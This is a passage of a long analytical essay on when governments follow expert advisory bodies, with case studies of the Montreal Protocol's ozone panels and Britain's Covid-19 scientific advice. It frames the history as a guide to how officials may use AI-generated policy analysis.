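# When Governments Follow Expert Advice, and What That Predicts for AI-Generated Policy Analysis

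## What advisory bodies do and how uptake is measured

An advisory body is a group of experts whom a government, or the states that belong to a treaty, formally asks for advice. It can study a question, publish findings and recommend a course of action, but the minister, department, public authority or state it advises makes the decision and may follow the recommendations fully, partly or not at all. Governments use such bodies in many areas, including medicines, vaccines, pollution, climate and finance, and political scientists have studied for decades what happens to the advice. Officials have now begun to receive forecasts, evidence summaries and option papers produced by AI systems. There is no long record of what governments do with these, so the record of human experts is the nearest substitute.

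### Kinds of advisory body

British central government has many kinds of advisory body, which the Institute for Government, a London think tank, surveyed in *Government and academia* (2026). Many are standing committees, whose members serve fixed terms and advise officials as questions come up. A science advisory council takes a broad view across one department's work, while a scientific advisory committee has the narrower job of checking the department's data, testing proposed policies and advising on a single topic. A newer form is the college of experts, a roster of specialists whom officials can consult individually. Five central departments had one by mid-2026. The culture department's has grown to 58 members, who work unpaid for about five days a year. Much of what a college contributes is informal comment, so it probably leaves fewer written recommendations to count.

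Other groups exist for one project or one crisis. The Treasury and the Bank of England set up a panel of academics in 2024 to help with work on a digital pound. In an emergency, the government's crisis committee convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership depends on the event.

Treaty panels advise many governments at once. The member states set them up jointly, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did, and no single minister can accept or refuse their recommendations. The parties have to agree among themselves, and then each has to act at home. International organisations have similar committees. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a study of how committee design affects advice, treats the organisation's staff as go-betweens who help scientists reach agreement and then help decision-makers consider the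 result.

The United States also uses many temporary commissions, which the president or Congress appoints to report on a problem and then disband. Many of their members are retired politicians, not scientists.

Few of these arrangements are permanent. Britain's AI Council, which dates from 2019, stopped meeting in 2023 as the science department moved to more ad hoc advice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018 with hopes of becoming a statutory body, but it was renamed in 2024 and absorbed into its parent department and the Government Digital Service in 2025. The Trade and Agriculture Commission, by contrast, began in 2020 with no legal basis, and Parliament replaced it with a statutory body the next year. The Institute for Government argues that constant reorganisation makes members harder to recruit, keeps bodies from settling in and reduces uptake. It does not quantify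 the effect on uptake, so that claim is informed judgement. Closure also affects measurement, because the body's members are no longer there to ask whether the department did what it promised.

### Acceptance, implementation, influence

"Uptake" is a loose word for governments acting on advice. It covers both acceptance, meaning that the addressee agrees to a recommendation, and implementation, meaning that the addressee does what the committee recommended. Suppose a committee on flooding recommends that the environment minister install 400 new river gauges within two years. The minister agrees by letter a month later, but after two years engineers have installed 250 gauges. Anyone measuring implementation must then decide whether to count the recommendation as implemented, not implemented or partly implemented.

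Influence is the difference the advice made compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a committee recommends 400 gauges and the ministry installs 250. If the ministry had already budgeted for 200 before the committee first met, the committee's influence is about 50 gauges, an eighth of what it asked for. That estimate assumes the budget would have survived without the report. If the finance ministry would otherwise have halved it, the influence was 150 gauges. Advice can also have influence when its addressee neither accepts nor implements it, for example if the minister refuses but a local river authority reads the report and installs 30 gauges itself.

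*Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge thesis on American crisis commissions, notes that governments do not always adopt a commission's reforms even when they accept its conclusions. Measured uptake also depends on when it is measured. In January 2001 a US commission on national security warned that a direct attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, and the new administration largely ignored it. A count in August 2001 would have scored the commission's main proposal as a failure. After the attacks that September, Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill based on that proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002. Jordan Tama, a political scientist who studied more than 50 such commissions, describes the case in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011).

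The obvious summary of a record like this is a base rate, the share of past recommendations of a given kind that governments took up. Caygill, reviewing research on the British parliamentary committees that scrutinise departments, cites a 1993 study by Hawes in which the government accepted 60 per cent of the committees' recommendations on environmental policy. That rate may not mean the committees had much power, for three reasons.

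A minister who intends to act has a reason to commission advice, and one who doesn't can leave the subject alone, so recorded recommendations come disproportionately from times when the government was already open to acting. The rate at which governments adopted those recommendations is therefore weak evidence of how often they would follow unsolicited advice. Politicians also sometimes appoint a panel to put off a problem, which can bias the rate downward. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs that as president he had created commissions chiefly to keep his administration's gadflies occupied.

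A committee that expects the government to refuse a recommendation can ask for less. Caygill points out that weak recommendations are more likely to be accepted, which skews the results. A perfect acceptance rate may mean that the experts were persuasive or that they were timid, and it's hard to tell which from outside because bolder drafts never enter the record. Members occasionally describe how they shaped a report with its reception in mind. Slade Gorton, a former senator who sat on the commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks, recalled that members decided against writing minority opinions that would have weakened the report's impact.

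Advice and policy can also match by coincidence, when a government announces what the experts recommended but was going to do it anyway, as with the 200 gauges. Checking this takes evidence from before the advice, such as budgets, drafts and earlier promises, but researchers more often have to rely on what participants say afterwards. Tama cites a congressional aide who said that without the commission there would have been no Department of Homeland Security. This is some evidence, but it is one insider's opinion about what would have happened otherwise. Some advisory bodies work under an "act or explain" rule, which requires the recipient to follow a recommendation or publicly justify not doing so. The rule produces a far better record of which recommendations are accepted, but it doesn't make their influence any more certain.

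### Why governments ask

How much these distortions matter depends on why the government wanted advice. In the simplest case, it had a problem and needed information. Carol Weiss called this the instrumental use of research. Her typology, set out in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), also includes conceptual use, where research changes how officials think about a problem without settling any one decision, and tactical use, where officials use research as a strategic or symbolic move. A tally of recommendations misses the influence of conceptual use and overstates the influence of tactical use, because it records agreement with advice that changed nothing.

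*The political functions of expert knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) distinguishes two symbolic uses of expert knowledge. The legitimising function is to raise an organisation's standing and strengthen its claim to money or jurisdiction. The substantiating function is to support a particular position in a political dispute. In either case, officials may use advice to justify a choice they have already made, which is usually called legitimation. A government that seeks advice for this purpose will accept nearly all of it.

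Legitimation seems to have worked in some cases Tama describes. Ronald Reagan used a 1983 panel to win congressional backing for the MX nuclear missile, and a commission under Alan Greenspan gave both parties political cover for a compromise on Social Security. The general public may be harder to persuade. *Biden's Supreme Court commission probably won't sway public opinion*, an article in The Conversation, reports that presidential commissions have little influence on what people think of presidents' policies. Perhaps legitimation matters mainly for winning over other politicians.

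The least flattering account is that governments want somebody to blame. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians will give up control over a decision to escape blame for it, since voters feel losses more keenly than gains. Experts are natural candidates for the blame, but handing them a question limits the government's freedom to choose, and they can defend themselves. Koppl, Pronin and colleagues (2023) set out to explain, in *Bespoke scapegoats*, why so many governments set up ad hoc scientific groups for Covid-19 when they already had public health agencies. They argue that a government can avoid both problems by creating a new body for the occasion.

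Koppl and colleagues base their answer on four properties of ad hoc expert groups. Such a group is compact, visible and official, so it is easy to blame. The government can create and dissolve it at will, so its members have a reason to be docile. The government also chooses the members and can pick people who agree with one another. And because the members are experts, ministers can present the group as an authority that any responsible government must obey. Koppl and colleagues conclude that the purpose of these groups is political and not to find out what is true.

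They support this with case studies of the United States, Britain, Italy, Poland, Uganda and Sweden. In the most striking case, Poland's prime minister created a Medical Council in November 2020. Thirteen of its 17 members resigned on 14 January 2022, protesting that the government was ignoring their recommendations. A week later the prime minister replaced the council with a 29-member one that included economic and social experts. Sweden is the exception. It appointed no ad hoc group and relied on its Public Health Agency. Koppl and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the coalition, whose 73-point agreement with two other parties left it no freedom of action for a new body to protect.

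The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Koppl and colleagues call the study exploratory. They use the cases to find hypotheses, so the same cases cannot also confirm them. Some cases also fit the theory badly. Poland imposed its first lockdown, nearly as strict as Italy's, in the spring of 2020, before it had a dedicated advisory group to blame. Its council eventually objected loudly, although the theory predicts a low risk of this. Uganda's national task force was chaired by the prime minister and consisted largely of ministry representatives, which makes it a poor example of scientific advice. Sweden is the most worrying case, because Koppl and colleagues argue that its existing agency was a convenient scapegoat too. If a government is shifting blame whether or not it creates a group, creating one tells us little. All six cases also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the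 disease was new and ministers wanted specialists quickly.

Tama's commissions also count against the strong version. He grants that presidents and Congress often appoint them to escape difficult decisions, but they cannot control the commissions once appointed. After the Detroit riots of 1967, Lyndon Johnson created a commission under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois, and its report embarrassed him by implying that his own social programmes were failing. The report sold more than two million copies but produced no significant change in policy. Commissions of independent senior figures who report once are harder to control than a group that a minister can dissolve at short notice, so each account may be right about the kind of body it describes. A government can also appoint a panel to avoid a question and still follow its advice.

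### Credible, relevant, fairly produced

A separate line of research leaves motives aside and asks what the advice has to be like. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied American water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries, and proposed that information needs three attributes before decision-makers will act on it. Salience is relevance to a choice that somebody actually faces, at the right time and scale: a farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much. Credibility is whether the user finds the information scientifically plausible and its source trustworthy. Users often cannot check this for themselves and go by who took part and how. Legitimacy is whether the user sees the process as fair and unbiased, with attention to the concerns of everyone affected. (It is not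 the same thing as legitimation.)

Credibility, salience and legitimacy are all judgements by an audience, so one report can be credible to a ministry and suspect to a trade union. Cash and colleagues claim that each has a threshold, and that advice fails if it falls below any one of them. Their example of failed salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment. The parties to the biodiversity treaty were its main intended readers, and they largely ignored it because it did not address the questions they had to decide. Their example of disputed legitimacy is the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when participants from developing countries objected that too few of their scientists were involved.

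Improving one of these attributes can also weaken another. Involving officials early helps experts answer the right question, but it may lead outsiders to suspect that politics has shaped the science. Excluding officials protects credibility but risks producing a report that doesn't meet their needs.

The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the claim more cautiously, saying that efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they raise salience, credibility and legitimacy at once. Later writers have often dropped this caution. For example, *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, Oliver and Pearce's report for the British Academy, states that perceptions of these three attributes determine whether anyone uses evidence.

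That is too strong. Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist and vary by issue and over time, but not where they lie, so almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on a shortage of one attribute or another. The three attributes also don't seem to carry equal weight. According to the University of Vermont, a 2016 study of environmental research by Stephen Posner and Taylor Ricketts found that consulting widely with the people affected predicted policy impact better than perceived scientific credibility did. And the original cases mostly concern farmers, fishers and water managers, whose situations differ greatly from that of a committee reporting to a cabinet.

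So the claim is best treated as a hypothesis. The histories of ozone, pandemic and financial advice can test it only if panels are judged credible, relevant and fair based on what people said about them before the government decided, because any successful panel will look credible in hindsight.

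## Ozone: the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that commits its members, now 198 parties, to stop making and using chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of those chemicals, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. People who want governments to listen to scientists often cite the treaty as a model. But the parties did not appoint their expert panels until 1989, so the panels had no part in creating the treaty. Their contribution to what followed varies by chemical.

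### From a prediction to a ban

The ozone layer lies between about 20 and 35 kilometres up and absorbs ultraviolet radiation from the sun, though ozone makes up only 8 to 10 parts per million of the air there. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would deplete the layer. Nobody had yet measured any loss. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, but once they drift up into the stratosphere, ultraviolet light releases their chlorine, which destroys ozone.

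The sociologist Gareau (2010) recounts in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that American consumers acted before their government did. Sales of CFC aerosols in the United States had collapsed by 1975, and the federal government banned nearly all of them in 1978. The ban covered about half of American CFC use, the half that manufacturers could replace most cheaply, and other uses kept growing. Britain, home of the large producer ICI, resisted controls, as did France and Italy. In 1981 ICI and the American firm DuPont stopped researching substitutes, which were expensive. Some newer studies at the time predicted smaller ozone losses than earlier studies had.

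In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which set up cooperation on monitoring and research but did not require cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, an "ozone hole" that no model had predicted.

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal signed a treaty to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, cut them by 20 per cent in 1993 and bring the cut to 50 per cent in 1998. Researchers still disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and the delegates agreed to leave the hole out of their discussions. Research flights over Antarctica that same season tied the hole to chlorine, but scientists announced the results two weeks after the signing.

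Trade took up much of the bargaining. European producers dominated exports and wanted terms that would protect them, which North American producers opposed. Foreign firms also preferred a treaty to the risk that the United States would act alone and shut out their goods. Gareau cites the policy scholar Edward Parson's verdict that bargaining, not science, determined what the delegates adopted in Montreal. That seems right about the numbers in the treaty but less convincing about why there was a treaty at all. Although delegates had agreed not to discuss the ozone hole, it could still alarm the public and the producers' own scientists, and Gareau himself gives it a leading role.

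Expert advice had its clearest effect six months after the Montreal Protocol was signed. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, published a reanalysis of the ground and satellite records. It found that ozone had declined by between 1.7 and 3 per cent since 1969 over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, and that chlorine from human activity was mainly responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 4 March, DuPont's chairman had written to three US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would leave the CFC business. The treaty still allowed half of its production, and DuPont offered to end that too by 2000.

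Governments then tightened the treaty twice. At London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000 and added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list of controlled chemicals. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 11–16 July 2022*, 2022). In April 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that ozone was probably disappearing twice as fast as the treaty's panels had estimated, and in 1992 ozone over northern Europe and Canada fell to record lows. The US Senate voted 96 to 0 for the fastest possible phase-out. At Copenhagen in November 1992 the parties brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 and agreed to control two further groups of chemicals and the fumigant methyl bromide.

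Governments accepted a modest cut in 1987, when the experts still disagreed, and a ban once the experts agreed. They were able to adopt the ban so quickly because of provisions they had written into the 1987 agreement.

### How the panels work

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years from 1990, and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The parties endorsed the panels at their first meeting, in 1989. *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, by the Ozone Secretariat, describes today's three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which involves hundreds of researchers, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the damage to health and nature. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) assesses where a chemical is no longer needed and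 what a change would cost.

A panel's finding can become law without a new treaty. To speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, the parties can adopt an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. Under the original rule, an adjustment needed a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing half of world CFC consumption. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. The parties used both routes in 1990 and 1992. Parson considers the duty to reassess the most important achievement of the 1987 negotiations. It let delegates sign before settling how dangerous CFCs were, and nobody had to fight for a place on the agenda when the evidence got worse.

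TEAP has about 18 to 22 members and does most of its work through five technical committees of about 20 people each, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the parties jointly appoint them for up to four years. The committees' chairs choose the other committee members, with the agreement of each member's home government. About half the members are meant to come from developing countries. Members may not currently represent a government or take instructions from whoever nominated them. They meet without observers and work by consensus, but their reports must reflect minority views.

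TEAP's terms of reference also bar it from recommending policy, though it can recommend technical measures when the parties ask. It therefore phrases some suggestions very politely. In 2026 its fire suppression committee estimated that the world's usable stock of halon 1301, which puts out fires in aircraft cargo holds, would run out between 2031 and 2039. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026), the committee then suggested that parties "may wish to consider" changing how they handle requests for new production.

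Many of these experts come from the industries that have to change. Gareau reports that industry people made up most of the CFC expert committees, although the overseeing panel excluded CFC producers. The case for including them is that the engineers who build refrigerators know best whether a refrigerator can run on something else. A minister who wants to reject their finding also cannot easily dismiss it as the work of academics who don't understand the business. The risk is that they will report that nothing can replace their own product. The leaders of the first assessment kept CFC producers out in 1989 because they feared this. According to Parson, they met no such obstruction once they let the producers in.

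The committee on halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals, behaved more as a sceptic would expect. Its members could not agree on a full phase-out because the substitutes were imperfect, so they proposed a 60 per cent cut. The parties went further and ended production in industrialised countries by the beginning of 1994. This was possible because users had large stocks and learned to waste less halon, most of which they had been discharging in tests and accidents rather than at fires. In a count of accepted recommendations, this case would appear as a failure to follow advice, even though governments did more than the committee proposed.

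### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers use to sterilise soil before planting. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and growers of tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California used about half of that. The bromine in it attacks ozone much as chlorine does. Scientists first estimated that a tonne did 0.7 times as much damage as a tonne of CFC-11, a common CFC, and later revised this to 0.4. In the mid-1990s the panels calculated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step governments could still take.

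The committee that assessed alternatives to methyl bromide had 65 members, including methyl bromide producers who had no substitute to sell. Manufacturers and many users fought over its first report, in 1994, and attacked it on publication. Even so, the committee identified alternatives for more than 90 per cent of 1991 use. By 1995 most members thought that industrialised countries could halve production by 2001, while the rest ranged from those who would end it altogether by then to those who thought it could fall by only a few per cent. The parties agreed to a 25 per cent cut in 2001 and a 50 per cent cut in 2005. Two years later, when the committee reported that a 75 per cent cut was feasible, the parties moved much closer to that figure, agreeing to cuts of 50 per cent in 2001 and 70 per cent in 2003 and a full phase-out in 2005. Congress moved the American deadline from 2001 to January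 2005 to match, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

The parties also allowed exemptions. For CFCs, an exempt use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, a country had only to determine for itself that doing without it would cause "a significant market disruption" and show that there were no technically and economically feasible alternatives. The European Commission's *Commission Decision* repeats this test from the parties' text. Gareau sees the change from the CFC test as a shift from the welfare of society to the income of individual growers.

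Each country that wants a "critical use" exemption sends a request every year, and the methyl bromide committee assesses it before the parties vote. TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006) explains that the committee generally started from the last exemption the parties had approved for the same use. It reduced the amount where the request assumed a heavier dose than a standard one, or where an alternative already worked. It also allowed time for growers to switch, usually assuming that 10 to 25 per cent of them could. The requesting country bore the burden of proof, but the committee had to cite evidence for any cut it proposed, showing that an alternative worked in similar circumstances.

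The first decision was the hardest. In Nairobi in November 2003, the parties refused the American request for 2005, and the US delegate warned that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition" at home that supported international agreements. The parties called an extraordinary meeting for the following March, where the United States proposed 9,446 tonnes for itself. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* lists that figure beside the committee's recommendations for ten other countries. The meeting approved 13,438 tonnes for the eleven countries together, including 8,942 for the United States, according to the news site Expatica. For the other ten, the approved amounts match the committee's to within a tonne. The decision, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, describes the approved amounts as those TEAP recommended, so the American figure was presumably TEAP's as well.

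| Year of use | Party | Requested (tonnes) | Committee recommended | Parties approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Ten countries other than the US | — | 4,497 | 4,496 |
| 2005 | United States | 9,446 | 8,942 | 8,942 in March 2004; about 9,400 by December |
| 2007 | United States | about 7,400 | — | more than 5,000 |
| 2007 | European Community | 1,280 | — | about 700 |
| 2023 | South Africa | 20 | 19 | 19 |
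| 2023 | Canada | 5.0 | none at first, pending more data | 4.65 |

The table's American request for 2007 is 29 per cent of 1991 levels, the figure in EPA's *2007 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*, converted into tonnes. The approvals for that year come from Gareau. In the 2023 rows, the requests and recommendations come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2022 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2022), and the approvals come from the Ozone Secretariat's list.

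Where the table shows both a recommendation and an approval, they are almost the same. As a base rate, that is nearly perfect uptake, but it overstates the committee's influence. The committee worked to criteria that the parties had written, and by starting from the last approved exemption it built their earlier generosity into its next recommendation. Gareau says that the United States used local studies to override the committee, which had reported in 2003 that strawberry and tomato growers everywhere had workable alternatives. But the approved tonnages barely differed from the committee's recommendations. The United States had got its way earlier, in the wording of the test, which required the committee to judge whether alternatives would suit particular growers that year rather than whether alternatives existed.

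The American exemption for 2005 also rose. *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004), a bulletin from the campaign group Pesticide Action Network, reported that a second round of approvals in November 2004 raised it to 37 per cent of 1991 levels, or about 9,400 tonnes. That is almost exactly what the United States had proposed in March. With the other parties' approvals, the 2005 total comes to roughly 15,900 tonnes, about 85 per cent of the 18,700 that governments requested.

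American growers did not need that much. They used 7,170 tonnes under the exemption in 2005, and at some point that year American companies held nearly 10,000 tonnes in inventory, more than a year's supply. The parties' criteria allow an exemption only if existing stocks cannot meet the need, yet the committee did not account for stocks in its recommendations and told the parties that they might wish to do so. The parties had partly done so in March 2004, when they capped new American production at 7,659 tonnes so that the rest of the exempted amount would have to come from stocks.

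The committee itself remained split on some requests. At its 2006 meeting in Yokohama, it reached consensus on 86 of 90. The other four were American requests for tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries. Four of the 31 members present wrote a minority statement, disagreeing with the majority about how fast growers could change. The committee noted in its report that growers of similar crops elsewhere had mostly switched within about four years, sometimes because regulators required it.

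Governments asked to exempt 18,700 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and 40 tonnes in the 2022 round, when only Australia, Canada and South Africa were still applying. The delay also did less damage to the ozone layer than the tonnages suggest. Tonne for tonne, methyl bromide does 0.4 times the damage of CFC-11, so the 2005 exemptions were equivalent to some 6,400 tonnes of CFCs, about 3 per cent of what Americans sprayed from aerosol cans each year in the early 1970s. This comparison somewhat understates the harm from methyl bromide, which does much more of its damage in the first few years than CFCs do.

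### Were CFCs a best case?

Gareau argues more broadly that the CFC phase-out succeeded because it suited the biggest producers, so it is a poor guide to problems where nobody powerful stands to gain. CFCs were a mature product that small firms could make. Their replacements needed research, patents and capital, so a ban would push buyers towards the few companies that had all three. DuPont patented a process for making two replacement chemicals in 1988, and the large firms' returns on some of the new products reached ten times those on CFCs. The three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989. Developing countries, which had ten more years to comply, would meanwhile keep buying. The treaty was therefore a "best-case scenario" for large producers, and for the American and British governments that listened to them. With methyl bromide, the producers had no replacement to sell and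 the growers feared Chinese and European competition, and the same treaty, with the same kind of committee, produced years of exemptions.

The behaviour of the industry experts fits the contrast between the two chemicals. Experts whose firms could sell a substitute helped to find one, while those whose firms had none to sell obstructed the committee. For anyone designing an advisory body, the most useful finding in the ozone record is probably that industry members help when their employers have an alternative product to sell.

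The argument is weaker as an account of why governments acted on CFCs. DuPont's prospects of selling substitutes changed little between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the evidence changed. Gareau concedes that DuPont would probably not have come round so easily if ozone research had not persuaded its chief scientists. He also notes that Parson, whose history he relies on heavily, does not think the company consented for the sake of profit. The profits also depended on regulation, because few customers would pay more for a replacement while CFCs were legal and cheap. That is why DuPont and ICI could drop their research in 1981. The expectation of a ban created the market, and the science contributed a good deal to that expectation.

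Halons also fit the argument badly. No firm had a good substitute ready, yet industrialised countries stopped producing halons before they stopped producing CFCs. Gareau attributes the earlier halt to efficiency, since users could waste less. But if a cheap fix counts as an economic interest, the claim about producers' profits becomes a much less surprising and probably true one, that governments act on advice more readily when acting is cheap.

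Methyl bromide offers another test, because growers in many countries used it and none of their suppliers stood to gain from a ban. If producers' gains decided the matter, progress should have been slow everywhere. But tomato growers in Australia, Japan, New Zealand, Portugal, Spain and Britain had stopped using it by the end of 2006, and Italy's had cut their use by more than 95 per cent, partly because of European licensing. The United States accounted for over 90 per cent of world exemptions by 2009. It was set apart by a well-organised farm lobby and a government willing to threaten the treaty on that lobby's behalf. Its growers also faced local restrictions on one of the main alternatives, which is a legitimate reason for going slower.

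Gareau, writing in 2010, expected further phase-outs to be sluggish at best. By the 2022 round, exemption requests were 99.8 per cent below those for 2005, although much of that fall had already happened when Gareau wrote. The argument helps explain why advice that threatens an organised industry with no replacement to sell can take a decade longer to have its full effect, but it predicts the outcome poorly, because the reassessments continued every year and the exemptions shrank. Two chemicals, or three with halons, are also too few to separate the effect of producers' profits from that of other differences, such as the wording of the exemption test.

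### Kigali, CFC-11 and the decisions of 2026

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) have replaced CFCs in many products. They do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add HFCs to the treaty, extending it from ozone to climate. Because this was an amendment, each country had to ratify it, and 176 of the 198 parties had done so by November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

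Most statements of this kind rest on governments' own reports, and in 2018 scientists showed how misleading those can be. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although the parties were declaring almost no production. A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up its inspections, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Advice worked quickly here, partly because the ban already existed and the Chinese government did not defend the production. But the scientists could locate the source only because stations happened to be downwind of it.

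The panels have since found a similar discrepancy for HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing with 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over a century. Factories appear to release more of it than governments report. The 2024 discussion of HFC-23 was among the most heated of that year's meeting, according to the research institute IISD. The parties met again in Kigali in November 2026 and received an update from two of the panels. They encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis, but did not reach a decision on new monitoring stations for the regions that lack them. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that possible host countries were worried about legal liability and control of their data.

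Funding was the largest item at the Kigali meeting. Every three years TEAP estimates how much the Multilateral Fund needs for developing countries to meet their obligations, and the parties then negotiate a sum. In July 2025 several governments asked for more transparent calculations, and one questioned the assumptions behind the previous estimate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-seventh meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2025). In May 2026 TEAP estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.282 billion to $1.755 billion. The parties requested further work in July, and the revised range was only about 4 per cent lower, at $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, allAfrica reported during the meeting.

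The parties agreed on $695 million, which is 56 per cent of TEAP's lowest figure and 41 per cent of its highest. Only $360 million of it is new money. The previous round, for 2024–2026, came to just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to the IISD.

The secretariat calls the sum adequate, while EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought it fell short of real needs. The lower figure has some justification. The other $335 million is money left over, equal to about a third of the previous round, which suggests that countries could not spend the fund as fast as earlier estimates assumed. TEAP also assumed that all 19 developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment in April would ratify it by 2029, which raises its estimate. But a gap of nearly half is hard to explain by method alone, and the donors who negotiate the sum also pay it.

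The parties readily settled technical matters at the same meeting. They approved a new method of destroying waste refrigerant gases and cut the methyl bromide committee's reporting to once every two years because it now has so little to assess.

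## Pandemic advice in Britain before and during Covid-19

Advisers in a pandemic have far less time to correct a bad estimate than the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who can do so at their next assessment, at most four years later. In March 2020 Covid-19 infections in Britain were doubling every few days, and a group of scientists had to help ministers decide whether to shut most of the country. The record of what the scientists advised and what ministers did is unusually full because the government set up a public inquiry in 2022 under Heather Hallett, a retired judge.

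The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has ten investigations, called modules. Module 1 covers preparations before 2020, and Module 2 covers the decisions of the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The inquiry heard 166 witnesses in person for Module 2, according to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025). The public can read more than 7,000 documents from the period, including WhatsApp messages and private diaries. Some of them are in BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

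### Lessons from 2010 and 2016

Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the government's response to the 2009–10 swine flu pandemic, wanted ministers to receive "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice", and the government adopted that as its standard method. Hine also found that officials had made poor use of the behavioural scientists who advised on public communication. According to Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the government again underused its behavioural science group during Covid-19, when the group worked alongside rival teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street.

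In October 2016 some 950 people spent three days on Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with one and listed 22 lessons. By June 2020 the government had completed only eight (36 per cent), partly because officials had moved to planning for a departure from the European Union without a deal. The low rate probably overstates how much completing the rest would have helped against Covid-19, because the exercise assumed an influenza virus that had already spread widely. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, and its participants asked for options for quarantining people who had been in contact with a case.

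None of the four UK nations had built the means to trace contacts on a large scale. Public Health England, the agency responsible for outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to a new test-and-trace service. In Northern Ireland, the health department worried about staffing at its Public Health Agency in 2017 and 2018, and the agency entered the pandemic with less capacity than it had during swine flu.

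The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy dealt with influenza and assumed that a new virus would spread, so planners concentrated on coping with the illness and deaths. The Inquiry criticised ministers for not questioning their experts enough and the experts for groupthink. Planning therefore failed both because officials left many recommendations undone and because the experts had spent much of their effort on a different disease.

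Planners had also never assessed the economic risk of a lockdown. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2024) called this "a devastating blow to the lockdown consensus", but in Module 2 Hallett rejected the argument that the four governments were wrong to lock down in March 2020.

### How SAGE worked

The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance in 2020, chairs SAGE, the emergency science group, and chooses its scientists. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, co-chaired it because this emergency concerned health. SAGE first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020 and had met 105 times by February 2022, during its longest activation. More than 350 scientists contributed, many of them through sub-groups such as the modelling group SPI-M-O and the behavioural group SPI-B. SAGE did not make policy, and its remit did not cover the economic effects of restrictions.

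Most requests for advice came at first from the secretariat of COBR, the government's crisis committee, and from May 2020 from a new Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Departments also sent requests straight to the sub-groups, some with what one chair called "almost impossible timescales". Vallance complained that many questions were too detailed for the evidence, while SPI-B's chairs found the ones they received vague. The modellers did much of their work on their own initiative.

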